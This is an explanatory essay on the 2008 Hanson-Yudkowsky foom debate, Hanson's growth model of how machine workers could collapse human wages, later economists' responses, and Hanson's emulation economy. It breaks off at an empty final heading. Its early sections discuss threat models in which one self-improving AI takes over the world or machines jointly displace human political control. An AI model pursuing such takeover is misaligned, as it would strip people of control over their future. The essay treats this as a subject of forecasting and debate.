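# Gradualist AI forecasts that predicted the end of human dominance: Robin Hanson, the 2008 foom debate and the emulation economy

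## What were Hanson and Yudkowsky arguing about in 2008?

In the AI-foom debate, a series of blog posts mostly from November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about what would happen once machines matched the human mind. Yudkowsky thought there was a serious chance that one AI, built by a small team, would improve itself so fast that it could take over the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He expected the change to come through many competing firms, and probably through computer copies of particular human brains rather than ordinary AI research.

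Hanson was the more reassuring of the two about a sudden takeover, but in the future he thought more likely, humans still lose nearly all paid work and survive at the edge of an economy that belongs mostly to others. He first described this future in 1994 and later expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016).

### The exchange

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), an e-book of some 730 pages, contains nearly everything the two wrote to each other. Hanson, who had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, taught economics at George Mason University. He described his style as applying standard methods, above all what economists know about growth, to unusual topics. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, which he had helped to found in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His subject was "Friendly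 AI", a machine whose goals would stay good for people however powerful it grew.

Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, and had already argued there in June 2008. Hanson resumed the debate in November with a puzzle about an imaginary company, and they exchanged posts, often daily, until mid-December. Two guests wrote about copied brains on 22 November. Carl Shulman argued that the first project to succeed could put copies of its own engineers to work and pull far ahead. James Miller feared a race between the American and Chinese militaries.

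Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the title of the e-book suggests. On 18 November Hanson listed the points he thought they shared: machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, its impact would be almost unprecedented, and someone should be working on making it friendly. They differed modestly on whether copied brains or hand-written AI would come first. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

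Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about why they still disagreed. Both knew the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that two ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who each know the other's estimate, cannot go on disagreeing. Yudkowsky found their continued disagreement embarrassing. The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), was less troubled, since nobody can say which starting assumptions are correct. He attributed the disagreement largely to habits of thought. Hanson prefers to extend past trends, while Yudkowsky works out mechanisms and reasons from them to things nobody has seen yet. Häggström leaned somewhat towards Yudkowsky.

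In June 2011 the two debated before an audience at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. Before the debate 45 people were for and 40 against. Afterwards 32 were for and 33 against, so Hanson "won" mainly because more of Yudkowsky's supporters had become undecided. Hanson remarked that the result probably had little to do with him, because contrarians usually win such votes. Two years later MIRI published the e-book, with a transcript of the evening, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report by Yudkowsky. Hanson returned to the subject once more in 2014, as Dai and Crowley note in a LessWrong reference page that shares the e-book's title, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky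 AI-Foom Debate*.

### Five terms

*Foom* is slang for a very fast, self-reinforcing rise in one AI system's abilities. The system improves its own program, the improved version is better at making improvements, and the cycle repeats. Similarly, a microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up the speaker's sound and sends it back louder, and within a second the room is full of howling. If the microphone is farther away, the echo dies out. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to stall or to accelerate rapidly, and thought that a smooth course in between would take an implausibly exact balance of forces.

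A *local intelligence explosion* is a foom that stays inside one project or machine and leaves it able to overpower everyone else. Yudkowsky liked to call it a brain in a box in a basement. Hanson illustrated the idea with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools, uses them to make better tools, and keeps the best ones to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most of the world's industries.

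In a *distributed takeoff*, machine ability also grows fast, but across many firms and countries, with no single winner. Mobile phones spread this way. They changed daily life almost everywhere in about twenty years, but the companies that made handsets, chips, networks and software needed, copied and overtook one another.

A *brain emulation*, or *em*, is a computer model of one particular human brain. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, model how each kind of cell behaves, and run the whole model on a computer. Programs that run old video games do something similar. They imitate the original console, so nobody has to rewrite a game or understand how it works. If the model were good enough, an em would think and talk like the person whose brain it copied, and its owner could copy it as easily as any other file. Hanson called them "uploads" in 1994 and "bots" in his post of 22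 November 2008. In the comments on that post he suggested "ems", which he used in his later posts.

*Singleton* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a world order with one decision-maker at the top, which need not be a tyrant or a machine. A block of flats with an owners' association is a singleton on a very small scale, since the residents live more or less as they please but the association makes the final decision on what nobody may do. Yudkowsky's examples included a superintelligent AI, a world government with its own army, and a kind of galactic operating system that 80% of the population could control by vote. A local intelligence explosion is one route to a singleton, and treaties would be another. Yudkowsky said that if the explosion turned out to be impossible, he would want emulations to set up some such central authority by agreement.

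### What "gradual" leaves unclear

Calling Hanson the gradualist of the pair causes a good deal of confusion because it conflates how fast the world changes, whether one project pulls ahead of the rest, and how humans fare.

Hanson was not a gradualist about speed. He found that long-run growth had been steady except for a handful of jumps, which he associated with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From the spacing and size of those jumps, he estimated that another was perhaps due, that the transition would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to every month. Yudkowsky, describing Hanson's view, gave the present doubling time as sixteen years. An economy that doubles monthly grows by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096, in a year. In December Hanson gave a looser version of the forecast, with growth two or three orders of magnitude faster than today's.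 Starting from sixteen years, that means a doubling time between six days and two months.

Hanson put the chance that the old series would not continue roughly as it had at between a quarter and a half. Häggström thought there were too few data, and too thin an explanation of why the pattern should hold, to support a forecast. Hanson did not promise decades of comfortable adjustment. He came closest in a remark about the first stage, where he said that if brain scanning and modelling matured while computers were still too expensive, ems would displace human workers gradually as computing costs fell. If computers were already cheap when the last piece of modelling was completed, the change would be abrupt.

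Yudkowsky said his argument would hold just as well if foom took two years instead of a week, so the two men's timescales overlap. They disagreed mainly about whether one project would leave the rest behind. Near the end of the debate, Hanson said that "the real sticking point seems to be locality." On this question, the word "gradual" does fit him. He thought progress came from thousands of small improvements in many places, with no single decisive invention, and that the results would leak from one team to the next.

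Speed and locality are connected, though. A one-month lead matters little if the field takes thirty years to mature, but it may be decisive if the field takes a week. Yudkowsky joked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson accepted at Jane Street that, other things equal, a team is more likely to pull away the faster it progresses.

Answering both of those questions would still not tell us how humans would fare. A single all-powerful AI might be kind, while a thousand competing AIs might all find humans useless. Yudkowsky thought it much easier to argue that the machines would not race ahead of one another than to argue that they would not race ahead of us together. In his closing remarks at Jane Street, he pointed out that the evening had hardly touched this problem. He said that even if nobody won, those whose brains could not be upgraded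 would be left behind.

### Five ways for humans to lose their place

Losing one's place in the world can mean several things, and a person can lose some of them while keeping others.

- Wages: whether people can live on what their work earns.
- Share of wealth: how much of the world's property and income belongs to humans.
- Political control: whether humans make the laws and command the forces that uphold them.
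- Physical safety: whether humans can count on staying alive and unharmed.
- Values: whose idea of what is worth having shapes the world that later generations, of whatever kind, build and live in.

A pensioner may have savings and a vote but no wage, and a rich foreigner may have a house and police protection but no vote. Share of wealth is the easiest to misjudge, because it can collapse while everyone gets richer. If the economy grows 4,096-fold, as in the year of monthly doublings above, and the human share falls from 100% to 1%, humans own about 41 times as much as before.

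Hanson expected humans to lose their wages, most of their share of wealth and their control over future values, but to keep their lives and enough property to live on. His scenario also makes lasting human political control unlikely.

The evidence for this in the 2008 posts is uneven. It is clearest on wages, where Hanson expected ems to go on sale, profession by profession, once they cost less than the people they replaced. On wealth, he wrote that people of our era who lived on unproductively into the far future would probably hold some limited property rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, and so receive "a tiny fraction of future income, plenty for survival among such vast wealth." On safety, he said that ems would refrain from exterminating humans mainly because doing so would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among ems.

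Hanson said very little about politics. Shulman argued that a democracy with a large population of copied minds must either deny them the vote or hand them power, and that biological humans would become a weak and tiny minority. Hanson replied that talk of a weak minority was relevant only if one imagined wars, which addressed safety but left open who would govern.

Hanson said openly that he expected beliefs and values to keep changing, as they always had when each age added to what it inherited. When Yudkowsky asked for an example, Hanson suggested ems who were only mildly upset at dying, so long as other recent copies of them lived on. Yudkowsky asked what would be good about a future in which almost nobody cared about what he and Hanson cared about. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as he thought it was, not as he wished it to be, and that this particular change did not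 seem terrible to him.

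## Why would human wages fall even if machines arrived gradually?

Hanson's forecast that people would lose their wages rests on a growth model he had built ten years before the foom debate. In September 1998 he told a mailing list that he had finally done a formal analysis of how machine intelligence would affect growth, wages and population. In the paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers keep getting cheaper, as they had for decades, without any sudden invention or runaway machine. As computers get cheaper in the model, human wages rise for a long time and then collapse.

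### Complements and substitutes

Two things are *complements* if more of one makes the other more valuable, and *substitutes* if more of one makes the other less needed. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses hammers and hands as an example of complements. Extra hammers are worth little without enough hands to swing them, while a pair of hands is worth more when hammers are plentiful.

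The same technology can complement labor at one stage and substitute for it at the next. Hanson gave the example of horses, which carriages made more useful before cars replaced them.

Economists had worried about machines that replace labour since at least 1821, when David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles of Political Economy*. Ricardo had earlier thought that machinery benefited everyone, but he now argued that a machine that replaced labour could raise its owner's profit and still leave workers worse off. The next 177 years went differently. Hanson acknowledged at the outset that new machines had mostly raised the demand for skilled workers, and that computers seemed to have strengthened this trend. He wanted a single model that could explain the trend and show when it would end.

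He solved this by treating each job separately. Different jobs complement each other, since good accounting is worth more to a firm with good engineers. Within a job, though, machines and people are substitutes. A computer that takes over the accounts hurts accountants and helps engineers, and the overall effect on wages depends on how many jobs are still done only by people.

### How the price of computers sets the wage

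The simplest version of the model has one equation for the output of the world economy:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other kind of capital, including factories and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If labour's exponent, α, is 0.25, then 1% more labour gives about 0.25% more output. Hanson assumed competitive markets, so a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is αY/L.

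Machine intelligence enters through the labour term:

L = H + U

H is human labour and U is labour by machines good enough to do the same work. U is zero while such machines cost too much. Wages are then a fixed fraction of output per person, αY/H, and rise as the economy grows.

Once U is above zero, the outcome depends on investors' choices. Someone who buys a computer must earn the going rate of interest and recover the value the computer loses as newer ones get cheaper. If the price halves every two years, it falls at a rate of about 35% a year. With interest at 10%, a computer that costs $100,000 must therefore bring in about $45,000 a year.

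An investor can spend that $100,000 on an ordinary computer or on one that does a person's job. If machine workers earned more than $45,000, investors would build more of them until the extra labour pushed their earnings back down to that level. A human who does the same work cannot charge more than the machine. Two years later the same machine costs $50,000, so the wage falls to $22,500, even though the person is as skilled and hard-working as before.

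This argument holds whether somebody owns the machine workers or they are free and repaying the debt that paid for building them. Hanson noted that wages could fall below what a human needs to survive if machines could get by on less. He called the result Malthusian because the number of machine workers grows faster than output, so output per worker keeps shrinking.

### Ten years in the machine economy

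Hanson chose numbers he considered cautious. He set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology grows by 1% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years.

Before machine workers appear, the growth rate of output is

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year.

Output doubles every 16 years, much as the world economy was doing at the time. After machine workers appear, human population growth no longer matters, and labour joins computers as something that gets cheaper at 35% a year:

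(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year.

Output now doubles every 18 months. The top line is five times as large because the fast-improving input grew from 2% of the economy to 27%. The bottom line has roughly halved because the economy can now use its output to build workers as well as factories.

Hanson gave only the growth rates. The figures below come from applying his equations to an economy ten years after growth has settled at 45%.

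| | After ten years |
|---|---|
| Price of a computer | 1/32 of its starting level |
| Human wage | 1/32 of its starting level |
| World output | 90 times as large |
| Output per human | 78 times as large |
| Labour force, human and machine | about 2,900 times as large |
| Human wages as a share of output | from 25% to about 0.01% |

Suppose a woman earns $40,000 a year from her job and $10,000 from savings, and that humans as a group keep a constant fraction of all capital. After ten years, her job pays $1,250 a year and her savings bring in about $780,000. A neighbour who had the same job but no savings earns only $1,250 a year.

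After a conversation with Hanson, the economist Bryan Caplan summarised the forecast in *What the Future Holds* as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." The economist Julian Simon argued that people would keep getting richer as their numbers grew. The slogan fits the woman with savings only if she keeps what she owns, which the model does not guarantee, and it does not fit her neighbour.

Hanson expected readers to find 45% growth hard to believe, so wherever he had a choice he chose the assumption that slowed growth. When a reader suggested a model in which growth feeds on itself, Hanson replied in October 1998 that he had avoided such models so that nobody could accuse him of rigging the result. The paper does try one such model, in which technology improves with experience. In that model, lowering human labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months,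 and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. Hanson also cited his separate projection from economic history, which put the median date for a jump to a doubling time of one or two years at around 2025. That date has passed without such a jump, though he had called it very uncertain.

### One job at a time

In the simplest model, computers stay in their own part of the economy until they reach a certain price, when they can suddenly do every human job equally well. This makes the model poorly suited to studying gradual change.

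Hanson's second model removes the sudden step, so machine intelligence has no single date of invention. He ranked all jobs by how large an advantage humans have over computers. Computers do every job below a border in this ranking, people do every job above it, and the border moves up as computers get cheaper. The same technology that handles payroll one year handles something harder a few years later.

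The human wage depends on output per person and the fraction of jobs that people still do. Early on, growth in output easily outweighs the loss of jobs. If computers go from 5% of jobs to 10%, the human share falls from 95% to 90%, a loss of about a twentieth, which a few years of ordinary growth would offset. Going from 90% to 95% is also a five-point step, but it halves the human share, so output per person would have to double to make up for it. The same steady process produces both the rise and the fall in wages, so a long record of rising wages is weak evidence that they will keep rising.

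The middle of the transition can go quickly. In Hanson's example, people's advantage over computers is three times as great in the job three-quarters of the way up the line as in the job one-quarter of the way up. Computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows by 22% a year. Machines then go from doing 25% of jobs to doing 75% in four years. Hanson did not work out what happens to wages, but his equations imply it. People's share of jobs falls to a third of what it was, so wages fall by about a quarter even though output per person rises by a factor of 2.25.

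In a third version he separated hardware from software and education from other capital, and the pattern survived.

A decade later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson described the same model as a landscape of jobs, with machines as a rising ocean. The ground is higher where humans have a greater advantage, as in gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing. On a steady slope the water covers jobs gradually, but on a wide plateau a small further rise covers a huge number at once. Hanson expected a plateau if the first cheap machine minds were emulations, because a copied brain would be about as good as a person at nearly everything. The slope would be steadier for machines that were very good at some tasks and very bad at others.

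### If customers insist on a human

Hanson allowed for one way human wages could keep rising after machines could do everything. Some customers may want a service *because* a person provides it, perhaps for the status of having a human waiter, and no machine can compete for that job, however cheap or skilled.

If such services keep a constant 5% of the economy, human wages rise along with output per person. The economy grows more slowly, doubling every 27 months instead of every 18. Wages still fall at first, because human labour's share drops from 25% of output to 5%. Output per person must then grow fivefold before wages recover, which takes a little over five years at that rate.

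The argument depends on whether the 5% holds up, and Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, examines that question most carefully. Trammell begins with the case that it will. Someone with a warehouse full of cars, clothes and food would at some point prefer one concert ticket to another doubling of everything else. The supply of human workers stays at no more than one per person while machine-made goods multiply without limit, so even a mild taste for human performance could leave people spending nearly all their money on it.

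Trammell nonetheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero. Land, historical artefacts and natural beaches stay scarce, as human attention does. Some spending, such as on weapons, lawsuits and advertising, is a contest in which nobody ever has enough. Time is also limited, so an evening with a human performer means giving up something a machine has made far more enjoyable. People might decline the performance even if it were free, just as most would turn down a free horse ride to work.

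His main argument, though, is that inventors keep creating new things for people to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and that singers would eventually earn most of the country's income. Instead, people came to want cars and telephones. Nobody else can make Coca-Cola's original drink, but its share of American soda sales has fallen from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth now because other firms kept inventing new drinks.

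The argument is by analogy, and Trammell grants that human performers may be different. People still pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers. But the arts, entertainment and recreation now make up only 1.1% of the American economy, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6%, so Hanson's 5% would need a lot of human service outside that sector.

Wages can hold steady or rise even if labour's share of output falls. With output doubling every 27 months, wages would stay level even if that share shrank by about a quarter every year. Trammell takes no position on whether wages will rise in absolute terms, and economists disagree much more about that than about labour's share.

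### Could wages fall below subsistence?

In January 2025 the research institute Epoch AI published a blunt version of Hanson's conclusion, Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Barnett (2025) guessed that human wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below the cost of staying alive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical work.

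Barnett gave separate arguments for the short run and the long run. In the short run, machine workers may multiply much faster than the things they work with. The world's computing power routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. When there are many workers and too few railways, each extra worker adds little.

Barnett thought technical progress might still keep wages high for many years, since machine workers could also build infrastructure and do research. But he argued that progress must eventually end. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress ends, land and energy will still be scarce, and each additional machine worker will leave less of them for other workers.

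In the farming age, wages had a floor because starvation reduced the number of workers when pay fell too low. Machines remove that floor, so wages can fall to the cost of running a machine worker, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

Critics often bring up *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Barnett replies, correctly but incompletely, that the principle guarantees people will have something worth doing but not what the work will pay.

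Another common objection is that AI is capital, and more capital has raised wages ever since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson's model addresses this. A machine worker is capital in the sense that someone invests in it, but its effect on wages depends on whether it does the same job as the human worker or a different one. Barnett, like Hanson, was writing about wages, not living standards. He was optimistic overall because people could live on investments, welfare and charity.

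### When do extra workers make each worker worth less?

Two weeks later, Trammell examined the reasoning behind such forecasts in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. Trammell pointed out that if a kilowatt-hour of electricity could do a day's skilled work, it would become very valuable, and the owners of power stations could charge accordingly. Many people take the current price of electricity for granted when they find it obvious that nobody will pay a decent wage for work that a robot can do for the price of a kilowatt-hour. Cheap robots lower the wage in an occupation if they enter only that one in large numbers, but they don't necessarily lower wages if they enter every occupation at once.

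What happens then depends largely on *returns to scale*. Returns are constant if doubling all the workers and machines exactly doubles output, and decreasing if output less than doubles, for instance because the land has not doubled. Trammell set out the possibilities in a grid.

| Returns to scale | People and machines still complement each other a little | People and machines are interchangeable |
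|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Unclear |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

The exponents in Hanson's model add up to 0.77, which means decreasing returns. He chose this deliberately to keep growth from running away, but it also causes much of the fall in wages. Investors can drive the wage down to the cost of a machine only if each additional worker is worth less than the one before. With constant returns, they can add workers and equipment together without reducing anyone's productivity, so cheaper machines may raise investors' returns instead of lowering wages.

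Economists usually assume constant returns, and proofs that new technology raises wages generally depend on that assumption. *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), a post on the blog Digitopoly, points to one such proof, which shows that average wages rise if capital goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have been doing.

In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income in the real economy at under 5%, with no clear upward trend. Hanson's exponents, by comparison, leave 23% for whatever cannot grow.

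The share of income that goes to resources affects how nearly interchangeable people and machines would have to be for wages to fall. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. Trammell and Korinek used the treatment of land from the 2001 version of Hanson's paper to derive a condition for wages to rise when all progress goes into machines. Under their formula, wages can rise at any elasticity below 20 if resources receive 5% of income. At Hanson's 23%, the limit is a little over 4. If people and machines are perfectly interchangeable, wages fall in either case. A small remaining difference between people and machines could therefore keep wages rising in an economy with few scarce resources, but would be less likely to do so in Hanson's.

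Trammell and Korinek also describe an economy in which wages fall even with constant returns and no shortage of resources. People and robots share the same equipment. If robots get cheaper faster than equipment does, firms build many robots for each piece of equipment, and every worker, human or machine, has less equipment to work with. Barnett's railways are an example. The wage then changes each year by the growth rate of general productivity, minus equipment's share of output multiplied by the rate at which robots get cheaper.

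With Hanson's figures of 1% productivity growth, robots getting cheaper at 35% and equipment at a third of output, that formula gives a fall in wages of about 10% a year. After ten years, wages are at roughly 35% of their starting level, compared with 3% in his own model. Decreasing returns therefore account for most of the collapse in his model, but wages still fall steeply without them as long as robots keep getting cheaper so much faster than everything else.

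Barnett commented on Trammell's post that they seemed to agree about the conditions. Trammell replied that he might be more pessimistic, because investors could also move capital from tools that help people to machines that work alone. By June 2026, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him, Trammell was head of economics at Epoch, the institute that had published Barnett's essay.

The most reassuring recent result comes from *We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025). The paper keeps Hanson's principle that a worker earns what it would cost to replace them, which here is the price of the computing power needed to do their work. In Restrepo's model, though, the value of a unit of computing settles at a fixed level instead of sinking towards zero, so wages stop growing but do not vanish. Labour's share of income still goes to zero, because computing power keeps expanding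 and the number of people does not.

Restrepo also proved that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and worked as before, they would produce what they used to earn. If they were earning less than that in the AGI economy, moving would raise total output, so in a competitive economy they would already have moved.

This works only if nothing but computing power and human skill is scarce. Settlers in the zone also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the machine economy for both. Restrepo replied that the sum of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour. That is true of people as a group, but a tenant farmer owns no land and would not receive the income from it.

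### Would a slower transition protect wages?

Restrepo analyzed two kinds of transition. In the first, the software for a job exists before there is enough computing power to use it widely. Automation then spreads smoothly, workers move a few at a time into tasks that machines don't yet do, and total wages rise throughout. In the second, computing power is plentiful but the software doesn't exist yet, and firms adopt it as soon as it arrives. People with the last skill in their line of work that machines lack may earn a large premium for years and then suddenly lose it.

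In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh ranked tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. If there is no upper limit to how demanding human tasks can be, and enough very demanding ones remain, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save. In their simulations with a limit, wages collapsed whether full automation took twenty years or five.

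Wages can also fall before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than the economy accumulates capital. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, so labour is no longer scarce. If there is a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate, wages recover once capital catches up. Korinek and Suh found that slowing automation could bring workers large gains but would reduce output by a growing amount. Reserving some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, could have a similar effect if there were enough of them.

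Trammell objected to how Korinek and Suh calculated the level at which wages would settle. They fitted an equation to today's economy, then made people and machines interchangeable while holding another number in the equation fixed. Trammell showed that one could just as reasonably hold a different number fixed and get almost any answer, and he reported that Korinek agreed there was no particular reason for the original choice. In their joint survey, Trammell and Korinek treat the initial rise in wages as robust but say the level after full automation cannot be determined from the data.

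They also show why slow progress alone does not remove the problem. Suppose robots never improve, and one that can do any job always costs $1 million a year. Nobody buys one while people earn $50,000. But ordinary growth keeps raising wages, and at 2% a year they reach $1 million after about 150 years. From then on, building robots is profitable, and adding capital no longer raises wages because investors can turn it into workers.

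## What would an economy of copied minds look like, and where would humans stand in it?

Hanson's growth model assumes that investors can keep adding machine workers until each one earns only what it costs. If the machine is a copy of a human mind, though, somebody has to be willing to live on that wage. In *If Uploads Come First*, an essay in the magazine Extropy, Hanson (1994) had already explained why he thought a handful of willing people would be enough. The economics of *The Age of Em*, published 22 years later, rests on the same argument.

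### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagined an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thought she might well agree if she expected the copy to have a life worth living, which would depend mainly on what contract lawyers earn.

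The copy can do without a sponsor if wages are well above the least she would be content to live on. She can borrow the price of her brain and body, repay the loan from her earnings, and still be glad to exist. The lawyer may also enjoy having her copies around, or dislike competing with them. All of this determines the lowest income at which the lawyer would make another copy, and she keeps copying as long as contract lawyers earn more than that.

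Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and each copied mind pays $10,000 a year for its hardware, energy and loan. Ann thinks life is worth living if she has $30,000 left after those payments, so she makes copies of herself until competition pushes the wage down to $40,000. Ben needs only $15,000, so he keeps making copies until the wage reaches $25,000. By then nobody wants to make another Ann, and most human lawyers have given up. There are more contract lawyers than ever, but a large share of them are copies of Ben, and many of those who used to do the job have lost it.

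The argument holds even if most people would refuse such a life, as long as there are a few people like Ben, enough that they can't agree among themselves to keep wages up. Without a law against copying, the other lawyers can't stop them.

Humans would keep their jobs a little longer in professions that no em has trained for. But if the pay covers the cost of training, lenders will finance a copy to learn the trade, and every later copy will already know it. Hanson expected some difficulties. People learn most of a job by working beside colleagues, which takes time, and a million copies of one person may run short of new ideas. He also thought early ems would have trouble with physical work, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers.

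### Who would multiply

Few people with valuable skills would work for bare survival today. Hanson agreed that if people's values stayed as they are, this reluctance would stop wages from falling below what he called the values limit, where almost no capable em thinks another copy is worth making. That limit is higher than the subsistence limit, where a further cut in an em's living standard would reduce its output so much that it could not afford even the lower standard.

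Hanson expected wages to fall below the first limit and approach the second, because copying changes which values are common. If children inherit their parents' values, the values that lead to the most descendants should spread over enough generations. Among humans this happens slowly, because generations take decades, children pick up ideas from people other than their parents, and the world has lately changed faster than selection can follow. Hanson mentioned the Hutterites, an American religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century, as the kind of minority that might eventually predominate.

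Ems remove the delay, because a new copy has exactly the original's memories, tastes and temperament, and can start work as soon as a factory has built its hardware. Each time wages fall, people who need a lot of leisure or comfort stop making copies, while people who value life even when it is hard continue. Lenders would speed up this selection, because they want borrowers who will repay. Hanson expected them to look for the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values." He thought somebody might also try drugs or torture to change an em's values, restarting from the same saved copy after each attempt. He did not recommend this, and suspected that people already varied enough to make it unnecessary.

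In the long run, selection would favour the line of copies that gets the best return on everything it invests in, including rest. An em who makes copies just because he likes having them around would be numerous for a while and then run out of money, while one who is too reluctant to copy himself would own less and less. Ems would therefore keep only the luxuries that make them more productive. They would have few children, since copying an adult is cheaper and the copy can work immediately.

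Attitudes to death would change in the same way. A new copy might have a small chance of making a fortune but be more likely to go broke and lose its hardware. Someone who sees losing the hardware as dying will refuse the gamble, but someone who sees it as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much will accept and, over many such gambles, end up with more money and more copies. Hanson gave Yudkowsky a version of this example in 2008.

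### What the 1994 essay offered everyone else

Hanson thought this could still leave almost everyone better off. Wages would fall, but total wealth would rise, and humans could share in it by owning part of a firm that lent to ems, who would repay the loans from their wages. A person with enough of these shares could stop working and keep getting richer.

That requires courts that enforce debts against ems, and people who own something besides their ability to work. Hanson suggested that people could sell a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He feared that many would not do so in time and would later demand that politicians fix the mistake. If politicians had to act, he preferred that they tax ems and compensate the losers rather than ban copying, although he noted that such a tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich if each copy counted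 as a person.

He also argued against delaying brain scanning, because waiting would make the change more sudden and more unequal. Computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held it up, so when the first ems arrived they could multiply and gain experience faster, leaving less room for latecomers. In the extreme case, billions of copies of a few dozen people would fill nearly every kind of job.

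Hanson advised people who did not want to become one of those few dozen to get used to the idea that their descendants would account for a shrinking share of the world's wealth and population, as "a rich but marginalized lineage."

### The em cities

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, asked what kind of society would grow up around such workers. He assumed that ems are cheap, that nobody understands brains well enough to do more than tweak them, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He then applied standard results from physics, engineering, economics and psychology, and tried to keep the answers consistent. In a passage Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson said he wanted to know what was likely to happen if nobody made a special effort to avoid it.

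According to the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters, most ems live in a few tall, hot, tightly packed cities. Racks of computers fill about half the volume, and pipes for cooling and transport fill the rest. Iced water flows in, and hot air rises into clouds overhead. The ems rarely look at any of this. Most work and play in virtual surroundings that are as beautiful as they like, where nobody is hungry, cold or ill. Humans live far from the cities.

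The cities are dense because ems think so fast. A typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel 15 kilometres and back, which feels to such an em like a tenth of a second, about the longest delay before conversation becomes awkward. Travel over greater distances is nearly impossible. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in his *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex that an hour's flight from New York to Los Angeles would feel like forty days. Some ems have robot bodies, and a body that moved as fast as a typical em thinks would be two millimetres tall.

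The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, so an hour of its experience costs about the same at any speed in the normal range.

Most of these workers would be copies of only about a thousand people. Hanson called the copies of one person a clan, and he expected the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. He gave a lower number in interviews, telling Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that most ems would be copies of "the best few hundred humans," and giving Horgan a similar figure in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, gives a range of a few hundred to perhaps a thousand. Even with a thousand founders, only about one in eight million people alive today would start a successful clan. Hanson compared these founders to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state.

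Talented ems would earn almost nothing extra, because a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. Once engineers had scanned a thousand suitable people and found a thousand useful tweaks, Hanson expected nearly all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. High pay limits how many lawyers firms hire today, so he expected em firms to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Wages as a whole would make up a larger share of the world's income than they do now, but ems would earn them instead of humans.

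Ems work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. At any moment most of them are "spurs," copies made for a task of a few hours that then end or retire. Spurs do the same work for a half or a third of the cost, but they don't pass on anything they learn. Alexander described a hospital that deletes its em surgeon whenever the working copy gets tired and starts another from the well-rested original. In the book, ems facing the end of a spur ask whether they want to remember the afternoon, much as the successful ems Hanson described in 1994 thought about the party.

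After a few centuries of experience, an em becomes mentally rigid and can no longer compete with younger ones. It can then retire by running very slowly. Alexander gave an example in which a year at normal speed costs $100. An em with $10 in savings can run at a thousandth of that speed for ten cents a year, which it can pay from 1% interest. Thousands of years of other ems' history may pass in the meantime. Hanson expected humans to be in much the same position, since they too would be slow and live on investments.

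### A year or two

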